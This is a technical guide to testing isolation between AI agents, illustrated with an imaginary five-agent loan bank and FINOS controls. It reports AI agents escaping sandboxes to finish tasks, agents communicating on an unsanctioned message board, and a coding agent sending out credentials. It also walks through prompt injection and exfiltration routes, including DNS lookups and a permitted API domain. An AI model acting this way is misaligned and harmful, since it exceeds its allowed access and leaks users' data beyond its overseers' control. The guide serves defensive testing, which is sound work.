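# Testing the isolation of AI agents: controls tests, penetration tests and compliance reports

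## What agent isolation is and why it has to be tested

Agent isolation means keeping the AI agents in one system away from each other's data, memory, credentials and tools, and away from networks they don't need. Companies rely on it because they now give agents access to resources such as customer records and payment systems, and an agent that malfunctions or comes under an attacker's influence should be able to damage only its own data and tools. Testing isolation means trying to cross these barriers to see whether they hold, and trying again after the system changes.

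An agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. Software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. This matters for isolation because the model itself only produces output. Any action the agent takes in the world goes through ordinary software, which can block it. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that share work, services or infrastructure.

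Take an imaginary bank that handles business loans with five agents:

| Agent | Job | Data it needs | Outside network access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads applications and the documents customers attach | Applicants' files | None |
| Research | Looks up the applicant's company and market | Company name, its own notes | A short list of websites |
| Credit | Scores the application and decides on the loan | Findings from intake and research, credit histories | One credit bureau |
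| Payments | Pays out approved loans | Approvals, account numbers | The payment network |
| Reporting | Writes summaries for managers and regulators | Records of decisions and payments | None |

Intake passes material to research and credit, research passes its findings to credit, credit passes approvals to payments, and both credit and payments send records to reporting. Each of the five agents could in principle send messages to the other four, which makes 20 possible one-way channels. The bank's work needs six of them, so the other 14 should be closed.

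An isolation boundary is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what one agent can read, change, call or contact. The bank needs such limits around six kinds of thing:

- Running processes. Each agent's code runs in its own sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container or a virtual machine. If research's code crashes or eats all the memory it can get, credit keeps working.
- Stored state and memory, including the caches and temporary files that designers tend to forget. Research should not be able to open the notes credit keeps on an applicant, and certainly not edit them.
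- Messages. A communications matrix, meaning a table of which agent may pass what to which other agent and by which channel, lists the six permitted directions. Payments accepts an approval only after checking that credit really sent it.
- Credentials. The key that authorises a payment exists in the payments agent's part of the system and nowhere else.
- Tools. Intake has no payment tool, and the payment service rejects calls that arrive under intake's identity.
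- Network access. Egress is the traffic that leaves an agent's environment. Only research, credit and payments have any egress beyond the bank, each to its own short list of destinations.

Shared services make agents harder to isolate. A shared service is a component that several agents use, such as a database, a cache, a message queue or a package repository. Each of these agents has a legitimate connection to it, so blocking direct access between two agents does little to isolate them if both can write to the same cache.

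Isolation also cannot stop false information from travelling along a permitted route, and no amount of testing changes that. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, a catalogue entry written for financial firms, includes a scenario in which a compromised document-processing agent feeds manipulated information to a loan-approval agent. In the five-agent bank, that information would travel from intake to credit, which is a permitted direction. Isolation can stop intake from instructing payments directly, and a filter can reject messages of the wrong type or format, but a false income figure in the correct format gets through. Catching it requires other controls, such as checking the figure against an independent record.

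### Boundaries and instructions

Suppose the bank wants to keep intake away from the payment service. It could write a rule into intake's prompt. Or it could provide no network route from intake's container to the payment service, and have the service reject intake's identity in case a route exists anyway. The two arrangements look identical in ordinary use, but they differ when an applicant's document contains hidden text telling the agent to send money (an attack known as prompt injection). The model may then follow the hidden text instead of the rule in its prompt, but the container still has no route to the payment service.

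Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows that instructions and training don't stop every attack. On a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. These rates are good for a model but would be alarming for a firewall. The failure rate can also be much higher than on the benchmark. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving the company's coding agent a routine-looking task that included sending out cloud credentials. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the agent's own user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the agent, by keeping the credentials out of its reach and blocking the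 outgoing connection. A simple test would have revealed the exposure beforehand. The tester stores a dummy credentials file in the usual place, tries to open it from inside the agent's environment, and checks that access is refused.

Being outside the model is a matter of degree, though. In one of Anthropic's designs, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user clicking "allow", can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. A tester therefore needs to know where the boundary is, who or what can grant exceptions to it, and whether the agent can influence that decision.

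Prompt rules and network rules also need different kinds of tests. A tester has to estimate a prompt rule's failure rate over many runs, and that rate changes with the wording of the attack. A network rule normally produces the same result for the same request until somebody changes the rule, so a tester can write down the expected result, run the check every night and treat a single unexpected result as a fault.

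### The FINOS control

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) briefly sets out the duty to test agent isolation in control AIR-PREV-022 of its catalogue of AI risks and mitigations. FINOS is a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation whose members include large banks and technology firms. Tetrate (2025), an infrastructure software vendor, announced that it had contributed the catalogue's additions on agents. The same press release promoted Tetrate's own product for enforcing them, but the control does not require buying that product.

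FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, the control's own page, gives its purpose as preventing the compromise or malfunction of one agent from systematically affecting others. Six principles follow:

1. Each agent runs in its own execution environment.
2. Agents' stored state, memory and learned behaviour stay separate.
3. Messages between agents carry authentication and encryption, and are subject to access controls.
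4. Agents reach shared resources only through controlled interfaces.
5. The institution defines and enforces trust boundaries between types of agent and levels of privilege.
6. A failure or compromise in one agent does not spread to other agents or to core systems.

Institutions should also regularly test isolation controls so that the controls "remain effective as systems evolve", conduct penetration tests aimed specifically at the boundaries between agents, and produce compliance reports showing that the controls work. Version 3 of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), dated October 26, lists the control as MI-22 and keeps its purpose, principles and three verification duties unchanged.

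The three duties take up 31 words, while FINOS devotes six sections to building the isolation, down to the minimum version of the encryption protocol. The control does not specify what testers should attempt or from where, how often "regularly" means, what counts as a pass, or what evidence belongs in the report, so a bank could satisfy the wording with one firewall check a year.

A less obvious gap is that much of the building guidance separates agents by type, giving each type its own container, database or schema, and service account. The bank will probably run many copies of the intake agent at once, each reading a different customer's documents. These copies could all share a database and a credential and still follow that guidance, so an instruction planted in one customer's file might reach another customer's application. However, the first principle calls for each agent to have its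 own environment, which could be read as requiring one for each copy. A tester has to decide which reading applies before writing any tests.

*Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, a FINOS development draft for a multi-agent reference architecture, reduces the control to two mandatory requirements: one agent cannot read or modify another's state without authorisation, and communication between agents is authenticated and segmented. This is an improvement because it is easier to tell when a system fails these requirements, but the draft has no test procedure either. The closest thing to one is in a neighbouring control in version 3, on pausing an agent for human approval before a high-risk action. There FINOS asks institutions to put enforcement in a component the agent cannot bypass, list the other routes by which the agent could achieve the same effect, and test whether any of them avoids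 the approval step. The isolation control would benefit from a similar instruction.

### Controls tests and penetration tests

A controls test is a repeatable check that a named control does what its specification requires. A penetration test is an authorised attempt, by people or software, to get past a boundary within an agreed scope. FINOS asks for both without explaining the difference, which is much older than AI agents. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, has separate entries for penetration testing and for assessing whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended" and producing the desired outcome. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, write that most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses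 that give more access than any single weakness would.

A controls test of the bank's egress rules needs both a negative test and a positive control. Suppose a proxy (a relay that all outgoing traffic must pass through) holds the list of permitted destinations for each of the five agents. The controls test runs a small script inside each agent's environment. The script tries to contact a forbidden destination, and this negative test passes only if the proxy blocks the attempt. The script also contacts a permitted destination, which is inside the bank for the agents with no outside access. This positive control shows that the test itself works, because if the network were down, every forbidden attempt would fail and look like a pass. The expected result is five refusals and five successes.

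Suppose somebody moved the reporting agent to a new server last month and forgot to move its proxy rule. The controls test would return four refusals instead of five, probably within a minute. A penetration tester with one week would most likely start with the research agent, which reads the open web, or the payments agent, which handles the money, and might never look at the reporting agent.

The penetration tester is much more likely to notice a problem with the list itself. For example, one of research's permitted websites might let anyone with an account upload files. An agent under an attacker's influence could then send customer data to the attacker's account there without contacting a forbidden destination. All ten results of the controls test would still be as expected, because the proxy is doing exactly what the bank specified.

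Anthropic had a very similar problem with its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. The agent needed to reach Anthropic's API, so the proxy allowed that traffic. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could lead the agent to upload the user's other files through the API to an attacker's account. The sandbox and the list of permitted destinations both worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting every function available there, and changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. Penetration tests are also a good source of new controls tests, because testers can routinely check a fix like this by sending a harmless request with a different token and confirming that the proxy refuses it.

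### What a passing test leaves open

A test can show that a boundary fails, but it generally can't show that one holds. Marcus Ranum, a security specialist quoted in ITPro's *Penetration testing*, says "you are not able to prove that a system is secure", only that it is vulnerable. If a tester gets one message from intake to payments, the claim that intake cannot reach payments is false. After a thousand failed attempts, the bank knows only that those attempts didn't work against the system as it was configured at the time.

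The government catalogue's discussion of penetration testing, which Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* reproduces, refers to a system's degree of resistance "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills. Scarfone and colleagues point out that real attackers don't have the same time constraint.

Controls tests can be somewhat more conclusive, because a narrow enough claim can have a finite list of cases. The bank can try all 14 forbidden directions over every channel it knows about, and the result is nearly complete for those channels on that day. But the test will miss channels the bank doesn't know about, such as a shared cache that nobody thought of as a channel.

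The gap matters more with AI agents than with most software, because the software inside the boundary may look for ways across. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a user's task, with no attacker involved. The company thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The evaluator METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A penetration test might last two weeks, but the bank's agents work every day, and any of their runs could include an escape attempt that no tester made.

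A passing result can also become outdated, because changes to a system can open a gap between its specified boundary and its real one. This gap is called drift, and the reporting agent's lost proxy rule is an ordinary example. If the bank had run its controls test the day before the server move, it would have recorded five correct refusals, and the record would have been out of date the next day.

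## Turning isolation requirements into claims that can be tested

A tester can't do much with the statement "our agents are isolated", because the bank could reinterpret it after almost any result. If research turns out to be able to open credit's temporary files, somebody can reply that the statement was only ever about the database. A testable claim prevents this by naming five things in advance: a source agent, a target, a channel, a forbidden effect and an assumed attacker. Here is one for the bank:

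> An attacker who can run any command inside research's container, but has no administrator rights on the host machine, cannot change credit's notes on an applicant through the shared database server.

A single changed note refutes it.

The attacks a tester has to try depend on the assumed attacker. The weakest attacker worth considering can only plant text in something the agent reads, so the tester has to try many wordings. A stronger attacker can run any command inside the agent's container. This is easier to test because a plain script can play the attacker, with no model needed. The same test also covers the weaker attacker for any boundary outside the model, because planted text can at most get the agent to do something its container allows. The exception is a design like the one Anthropic described, where the agent can get a privileged process to run commands outside the sandbox, so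 the tester has to try those requests too. An attacker with administrator rights on the host is stronger still, and a container probably won't stop them. The bank may accept that risk for research and put payments on a separate machine, but either way it should write down which attacker it assumed.

A claim should define the forbidden effect with similar care. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) recommends that evaluations distinguish which messages arrive, which authorisations pass, what agents propose and what tools commit. Suppose research sends payments a forged approval. The message queue should block it because research has no permission to write to payments. If the queue lets it through, payments should reject it because it lacks credit's signature. A test that only checks whether money moved would pass even if the queue rule were broken, as long as the signature check still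 worked. The bank therefore needs one claim for the queue rule and another for the signature check.

### From an inventory to 120 cells

The bank first lists its agents and their identities, meaning the accounts or keys by which services recognise them. This list should come from the system that issues the identities, since the design documents may be out of date. If intake and research share one account on the database server, the server can't distinguish between them. The claim that research cannot read intake's tables is then false, and the bank doesn't need a test to show it.

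The bank next lists everything each agent can connect to. Anything on more than one agent's list is a shared service, including less obvious ones like the log collector and the package repository as well as the database server and the message queue. For each service, the bank records which agents can write to it and which can read what others wrote, because an agent that can write to a place has a channel to any agent that can read from it. A cache that all five agents can read and write gives every agent a channel to every other, which covers all 20 directions.

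The bank can now draw up its communications matrix. All permitted messages go through the queue:

| From | To intake | To research | To credit | To payments | To reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | – | Company name | Application data | Blocked | Blocked |
| Research | Blocked | – | Findings | Blocked | Blocked |
| Credit | Blocked | Blocked | – | Approvals | Decision records |
| Payments | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | – | Payment records |
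| Reporting | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | – |

Messages are only one of six channel types to check in each direction:

- Network: opening a connection to the target's environment.
- Storage: reading or changing the target's files, tables or caches.
- Memory: reading or changing what the target carries over from one task to the next.
- Credentials: obtaining or using the target's keys.
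- Tools: calling a tool reserved for the target.
- Messages: getting a message into the target's queue.

Twenty directions times six channel types makes 120 cells. Six of them are permitted, all by message, so the bank has to show that the other 114 are blocked. Even intake and credit, which exchange data all day, have five blocked cells in the permitted direction and six in the other. The channel types overlap somewhat (an agent's memory may be stored in a database), but the choice of cell for a test matters little as long as the test exists. Resource exhaustion doesn't fit the grid, because one agent can starve every other agent on the same machine at once, so the bank should write a separate claim for each agent's processor and memory limits.

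The grid also assumes that each message has one recipient. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes peer-to-peer systems from broadcast ones. In a broadcast system, application data that intake sends to credit could also reach payments and reporting. A tester should therefore check all four other agents' queues after sending a permitted message.

Finally, the bank assigns each boundary an enforcing control and an owner, who has to fix it if a test fails. Three entries might look like this, each assuming an attacker who can run any command in the source agent's container:

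| Claim | Enforcing control | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Research cannot put a message in payments' queue | Write permissions on the queue | Messaging team |
| Intake cannot read credit's tables | Database roles | Database team |
| Reporting cannot use the payment key | Separate secret store for payments | Payments team |

The same control can appear in many rows, and one firewall policy might account for all 20 network cells. A row with no control listed is a finding even before testing, because if nobody can name the control that keeps intake out of credit's cache, that control probably doesn't exist.

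### Ranking the cells

A scripted attempt usually takes seconds, so the bank can probably run all 114 every night. It can't do that with tests that need a person, such as a search for unusual routes from research into credit's tables, so it needs to rank those. FINOS suggests classifying agents by data sensitivity, privilege level and risk profile, which is a reasonable starting point. A simple method is to score each source from 1 to 3 for how easily an attacker could take it over, score each target from 1 to 3 for the harm of reaching it, and multiply the two scores.

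As sources, intake and research score 3 because they read material from outsiders, credit scores 2, and payments and reporting score 1. As targets, credit and payments score 3, intake and reporting score 2, and research scores 1.

| Score | Directions | Blocked cells |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Intake or research to credit or payments | 22 |
| 6 | Intake to reporting, research to intake or reporting, credit to payments | 23 |
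| 4 or less | The other 12 | 69 |

These scores are guesses, and multiplying them has no deep justification. The score for payments to research is also far too low. It is 1, the lowest possible, but research is the only agent that can reach ordinary websites, so this is an obvious route for account numbers to leave the bank. The bank should move the three blocked directions into research up the list by hand.

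*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) ranks research gaps partly by how hard the failures are to see in ordinary logs, a criterion that is also useful for prioritising tests. A forged payment will probably show up in the accounts, but if research reads credit histories that it shouldn't, everything keeps working and nobody may notice for months. Attempts to read data therefore deserve more of a tester's time than the harm score alone suggests.

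### What the matrix leaves out

The most basic omission is leaving a shared service out of the inventory, because then no one writes tests for it. Finding such services takes other methods, such as planting a marker in one agent's environment and looking for it in the others'.

The 120 cells also count each agent only once, although the bank runs many copies of it for different customers. If all copies of an agent have the same configuration, one pair of copies per agent can represent the rest, which adds five pairs and 30 cells. The six permitted flows also need a condition: intake may send credit an application only under that application's own number. A tester can check this by sending an application under another customer's number.

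Connections to the outside world need their own table. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) divides isolation into five boundaries: user-agent, agent-tool, agent-execution, agent-agent and system-environment. The bank's matrix mainly covers the agent-agent boundary, so even with a complete set of blocked cells, research could still contact any website.

Chains of permitted flows are harder to deal with. Intake may not send anything to payments, but it may send to credit, and credit may send to payments. Counting such chains, 10 of the 20 directions are open instead of six. The extra four run from intake and research to payments and reporting. The bank can't close them without stopping its loan business, so it has to control what travels along them. The other 10 directions should stay closed however many steps an attacker takes, which can also be tested.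 *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, similarly treats security as depending on what state and authority remain reachable after an attacker's influence crosses a boundary.

Checking each step separately can miss an attack whose steps violate policy only in combination. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) splits each policy clause into three parts, monitors each part over the same stream of events, and combines the verdicts. In two military domains and one civil domain, the combined monitors blocked every attack with no observed false alarms, while using only one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks through. That perfect result probably won't carry over to a live bank, but the improvement from combining the monitors is a good reason to write some claims about sequences, such as that nothing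 from an applicant's file reaches a website through intake and then research.

A permitted message can also carry forbidden content, such as the false income figure. The bank can turn part of this problem into a claim, for example that intake may send research only a company name of up to 100 characters. It can test that claim by adding an account number in an extra field, but intake could still put an account number in the name field. Signatures don't solve the problem either. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* points out that a compromised signer can supply false claims that satisfy the policy. If an attacker controls credit, its approvals will still carry valid signatures, so they will pass the signature check at payments.

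### What evidence of isolation supports

If all 114 forbidden attempts fail, the bank has good evidence of isolation for the channels it listed and the attacker it assumed. This result doesn't show that credit makes sound loan decisions or that payments pays the right amounts. *AI Sandboxes*, a June 2026 framework by Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu, says more generally that isolation mechanisms can establish an isolation claim, but other assurance claims need additional evidence. The framework uses "sandbox" for the whole experiment around a system, including its monitoring and records, while most engineers would mean just the container.

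Their framework separates what happened in a test from any conclusion about deployment. The test result is stated in the form "in this sandbox, under these assumptions, the system had this property in the cases we ran", with a statement of uncertainty. It supports a conclusion about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify. These assumptions fall under six headings: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. For instance, if the bank runs its 114 tests on a staging copy, the results transfer to production only when both have the same firewall rules and database roles.

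The strength of the evidence is then graded on fifteen dimensions, each Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. (A fifth grade, Unclear, counts as Absent when supporting a claim.) The grade for a claim *D* can be no higher than its weakest necessary dimension:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions whose failure would invalidate the argument for *D*, and *e*(*d*) is the grade on dimension *d*. Suppose the bank wants to claim that an attacker who controls research can't cause a wrongful payment. Its evidence is Strong on containment and Moderate on observability, but Weak on attack injection, because the bank tried only simple scripts. The claim is graded Weak at most, and further containment tests won't raise that grade.

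Singh and colleagues apply the rule to agents tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two environments with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. Complete records can make the evidence Strong on observability and reproducibility. But concluding that the agent is safe with real accounts also requires evidence that permission gates contain its authority over those accounts. That evidence is Absent, so the conclusion is rated Absent regardless of the agent's task success.

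Their threat model overlaps with the five-part claim. It describes a threat by its actor, path, violated boundary, target and impact, and also records the relevant control, how it was validated and what risk remains. It covers attacks on the evidence too. If research can edit the test logs, 114 recorded refusals are very weak evidence, so the bank should add those logs to its list of targets.

The framework organises judgements, but the paper contains no new experiments showing that it improves them. The grade depends heavily on the choice of Rel(*D*), because leaving out an inconvenient dimension can raise it. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but a reviewer still has to notice it. The minimum is also only an upper limit, so several Strong grades don't prove that the claim is true. Still, the rule helps guard against the mistake of presenting many passed isolation tests as evidence that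 a system is safe in general.

### Generating tests from a description of the system

Keeping 120 cells up to date by hand is tedious, and a sixth agent would raise the number to 180. FINOS's Common Architecture Language Model (CALM) could automate part of this work. CALM is an open format for describing a system in a machine-readable JSON file. The file lists nodes, such as services and databases, and the relationships that connect them. A separate file, the pattern, defines which nodes and relationships the system must or may have. According to FINOS's *Patterns in CALM*, an added relationship fails validation if it matches none of the pattern's candidates. The bank could write a pattern that requires every permitted relationship, offers no others, and sets the maximum to the number of permitted relationships. A developer who then added a route from research to payments would get an error.

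This works only if the bank describes each message route as a separate relationship. An ordinary architecture diagram would show five agents connected to one message queue, so a reader couldn't tell the six permitted directions from the other 14.

FINOS's tutorial *Multi-Pattern Validation* runs these checks on every pull request (a proposed code change). It also requires an owner for each node and a data classification for each relationship, and the build fails if either is missing. Other requirements can go into CALM controls, but the bank should read a control's details before relying on it. The example control in FINOS's *Controls in CALM* accepts seven connection protocols, including plain TCP, which has no encryption of its own. A connection could therefore satisfy that control and still break FINOS's requirement to encrypt messages between agents.

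All of this compares one file with another. In *Enforcing Architecture at PR Time + Code-Gen*, a talk that also presents his own product, Registre (2026) notes that "CALM stops at definition" and leaves enforcement to others. His product links each node to a folder of code and blocks changes that connect two services without a declared relationship. In his example, a change to one file makes a trading service bypass the feed it is supposed to use. This is better than comparing descriptions, but it still examines code before deployment.

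To get isolation tests, the bank would need to write a short script. The script reads the six permitted routes from the CALM file, lists all 120 cells, and writes a positive control for each permitted route and a negative test for each of the other 114 cells. On every build, the pipeline deploys the agents to a test environment and runs the whole set. When somebody adds a sixth agent to the file, the script adds 60 cells automatically.

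Even then, a build-time check can't detect changes that bypass the build, such as the server move that removed the reporting agent's proxy rule. The CALM file would have stayed the same and passed every check. FINOS's *CALM for engineering leaders* says that architectural drift "is caught on every pull request", but this can only be true of drift introduced through a pull request. The *AIGF Certification Pipeline* from FINOS Labs, which turns the framework's guidance into machine-readable controls, is more careful. It classes roughly half of those controls as architectural, a quarter as runtime and a quarter as procedural, and acknowledges that it can't guarantee that runtime controls were applied on every execution. The bank therefore also has to run the generated tests against the production system, using harmless requests.

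Measurements from the running system help, but a low count of blocked requests doesn't show that the block is working. Gough's *JSON Schema Powering FINOS Architecture as Code* gives an example of a metric that counts requests blocked by network rules, with a warning at 10 and a critical alert at 50. The metric would reveal an agent repeatedly trying a forbidden connection. If the rule were missing, however, the connection would succeed and the count would stay at zero, just as it would if the agent had never tried.

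The generated tests also miss anything the CALM file omits. Building a second description independently and comparing the two can catch some of these omissions. FINOS has an example of this kind for its own software, with components and connections found by static analysis of the code. A cache that exists only in the production configuration could still be missing from both descriptions, so the bank should also compare them with a record of the connections its agents actually make.

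## Routine controls tests, layer by layer

Suppose a script in research's container tries to connect to the payment service and fails. The firewall may have blocked it, the script may have a typo in the address, or the payment service may be down for maintenance. All three can look the same from inside the container, so every negative test needs a positive control, and this one needs two. Research runs the same script against a destination it may contact, which shows that the script works. Payments contacts the payment service at the same address, which shows that the service is up. If either control fails, the failed connection is not evidence that the firewall works, and the bank should fix the problem and repeat the test.

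### What counts as a refusal

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) shows how many apparent refusals can turn out to be something else. The experiment gave 94 payloads, such as a command to delete a file, to an agent in a real sandbox and assigned each payload exactly one outcome:

| Outcome | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Tool or shell refused, with a genuine denial message | 57 |
| Approval step refused | 4 |
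| Agent itself refused | 5 |
| Could not run in this setup | 10 |
| Ran without effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |
| Ran with an effect | 5 |

Of the 94 payloads, a control refused 61, the five in the last row took effect, and the other 28 did not test the sandbox. The paper therefore reports five effects among 66 payloads, or 7.6%. Counting the 28 as blocked would give a block rate of 95% (89 of 94), but they are no evidence that the sandbox works. Only one of the five effects was a genuine escape. It deleted a decoy file outside the workspace and returned a normal exit code, with no denial message. The experimenters had to remove four transport defects from the test setup before they could trust any of these runs.

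A test should pass only on the specific refusal the control is supposed to produce. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents perform under enforced security restrictions, and checked the restrictions before each run. In its setup, a request to a forbidden website produces error 403 from the proxy, an attempt to bypass the proxy produces a refused connection, and a write to a protected directory produces a read-only error. If the bank expects a 403 and gets a timeout, the request failed for some other reason.

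The test record should include that reason. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for infrastructure that connects agents, requires testers to record the actual cause of each error and forbids silent retries. If a faulty firewall lets one connection in ten through, a test that retries until the connection is refused will always pass. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, counts an inconclusive result as neither a pass nor a fail. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) labels a result "mixed" when the attack fails but still does some damage. The bank should probably count a mixed result as a failed isolation test.

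### Where to run the tests

The script should run inside the agent's environment and under the agent's account. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments for evaluating computer-using agents, some of the firewall rules apply only to the agent's user account. Those rules wouldn't block an administrator who ran the test there under another account, and the administrator might waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Testing from somewhere more restricted is worse because it can hide a real fault. On an engineer's laptop, the office firewall may block the connection, so the test passes even if the agent's container has no firewall.

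The script should also call each tool directly, because an agent's tools may not all run in the same place. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing software development methods, ran agents in a sandbox that denied access to credential files. A check beforehand confirmed that the files couldn't be read through the shell. But the agent also had a file-reading tool that ran in the harness, outside the sandbox. No rule limited which paths that tool could open, so the agent could still have read the credential files. The bank should therefore repeat each file test with every tool that can open a file, and each network test with every tool that can make a connection.

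A tester could instead ask intake to make a payment. The model will probably decline, so no request reaches the payment service, and the tester doesn't learn whether the service would have rejected one. The tester should record this result as "not attempted". Tests through the model are still worth running, because the harness may add something the script lacks, such as a credential it attaches to every tool call. Watching the agents work is a poor substitute for either kind of test, because many runs may never hit a restriction. Under the strictest policy in Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, only 675 of 2,051 runs did.

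A refusal by the harness can hide a missing control in the same way. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a harness that checks each command before it reaches the sandbox and refuses those that name a protected path. A refusal recorded under "sandbox" may therefore have come from the harness. To test the sandbox, the tester needs a request that passes the harness's check, for example one that refers to the protected file by another name.

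The attempt runs inside the agent's environment, but whether it passed should be decided outside. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws, including scoring programs that shared the agent's environment or trusted output that the agent could alter. Their automated auditor got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. This is another reason to keep the bank's test logs out of research's reach.

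### Sandbox privileges and resource limits

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that both systems it examined let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, so even basic privilege tests are worth running. The script runs from research's ordinary account and tries to become an administrator, mount a filesystem, change a firewall rule and inspect another agent's processes. The test passes if the operating system denies each attempt with a permission error and the script can still start an ordinary program.

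A common false pass comes from reading the privileges of the wrong process. In Daytona, one of the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the container's first process has no special privileges. But Daytona also starts the container in privileged mode, which would give privileges back to code that runs in it afterwards. An inspector can also report a control as missing when it is mostly in place. In another product, Arrakis, this would have happened to an inspector who looked only at the main thread of the virtual machine software, which has no filter on its requests to the operating system. The other 32 threads do have one. Testers can avoid much of this confusion by attempting the forbidden action.

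Resource limits need a test with two agents. On a staging server, the research agent's container allocates memory until something stops it, while the credit agent scores a test application. The test passes if the research agent hits its specified limit and the credit agent finishes in its normal time. The tester then does the same for processor time, disk space and the number of processes. A false pass usually happens because a limit exists but is far too high. One product in the comparison had a cap of 76,946 processes and passed because the study accepted any finite cap. That was reasonable for a study of whether customers can add such limits, but a bank with five agents on one machine should compare the cap with a number it has chosen.

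### Network egress

The research agent needs the most extensive egress tests because it has legitimate access to some websites. Most of the attempts below are similar to the checks that Davidovich and colleagues ran:

| Attempt from research's container | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Open a forbidden website through the proxy | Proxy returns its refusal code |
| Open the same website without using the proxy | Connection refused |
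| Repeat with a numerical address and a different port | Connection refused |
| Repeat from a second program that the script starts | Same refusals |
| Contact the cloud metadata service, which can hand out credentials | Refused |
| Contact the control interface of the container platform | Refused |
| Look up a unique name in a domain the bank owns | The bank's outside name server receives nothing |
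| Open a permitted website through the proxy | Page loads |

The lookup test is the easiest to forget. Before a program contacts a website, it normally asks a name server for the site's address. This request can carry data out, because whoever runs the name server for a domain can see which names people look up. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that a sandbox mode in an Amazon code-execution service still allowed these lookups, although Amazon had advertised the mode as completely isolated. Amazon has since closed the gap. However, haitmg.pl, a personal blog whose author tested the service's other network modes in April 2026, reported that one of them still allowed lookups unless the customer added a separate name filter. The bank should therefore test every network mode it uses.

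A failed web request is a false pass for this test because it doesn't show whether lookups are blocked. An error message from the lookup isn't enough either, because the request may have reached the outside name server even if no answer came back. The tester has to check that server's log. As a positive control, the tester looks up a second unique name from a machine with open internet access and confirms that it appears in the log.

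*Preflight* (2026), a tool that checks software packages, instead sends lookups to an internal server that records them. This is a convenient way to see what a program tries to contact, but the bank would be testing the recording server rather than its production name server. The production server needs a test even if the firewall blocks everything by default. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, blocks all traffic by default but still lets agents contact the platform's internal name server. That server may forward lookups to the internet, depending on its configuration.

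The same design lists permitted websites by name because their numerical addresses change. However, the owner of a permitted name can point it at a different address, including one inside the bank, so the proxy in Davidovich and colleagues' setup checks the address again after each lookup. The bank can test this by temporarily permitting a name it owns, pointing that name at a harmless internal server, and confirming that the proxy refuses the connection.

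If the bank can't check the network filter on some platform, it should say so. *RecreationWorld* does this for its Android version, which removes secrets and avoids downloads but doesn't verify a filter on network traffic. The paper states that these measures don't establish hard network isolation.

### Files and storage

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) specifies a sandbox in four short conditions:

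$$\operatorname{writes}(P) \subseteq W, \quad \operatorname{reads}(P) \subseteq W \cup R, \quad \operatorname{net}(P) = \emptyset, \quad \operatorname{wall}(P) \leq T$$

*P* is a process together with every process it starts, *W* is the set of paths it may write to, *R* is the set of paths it may only read, and *T* is a time limit. Under these conditions, the process can write only in its workspace, can read only from the workspace and the listed read-only paths, cannot use the network, and can run no longer than *T*. Each condition is easy to turn into a negative test. Because *P* includes child processes, testers should also run each test from a child process.

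To test the first two conditions, the tester puts a file containing a marker in credit's storage and records the file's hash, a short code that changes if the contents do. From research's container, the script tries to list, read, change and delete the file. The test passes if every attempt fails, the hash is the same afterwards and credit can still open the file. The checks afterwards are essential because a deletion like the one in the 94-payload experiment produces no error message. For a database, the tester uses a marked row instead of a file, and the script makes the same attempts through research's database account.

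Testing only write access produces a false pass. Davidovich and colleagues made the system directories read-only but left them readable everywhere, and they point out that this protects against tampering but doesn't provide confidentiality. That was fine for their experiment, but in the bank a similar design would pass every write test while still letting research read credit histories.

### Agent memory and caches

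Agents often keep memories as short notes and retrieve the few that seem most similar to the current task. This makes it unreliable to test isolation by storing a marker in the credit agent's memory and having the research agent search for it. The search may return five other notes even though the research agent has access to the marked one. The memory service may also need a minute to index a new note, and a search before then won't find it.

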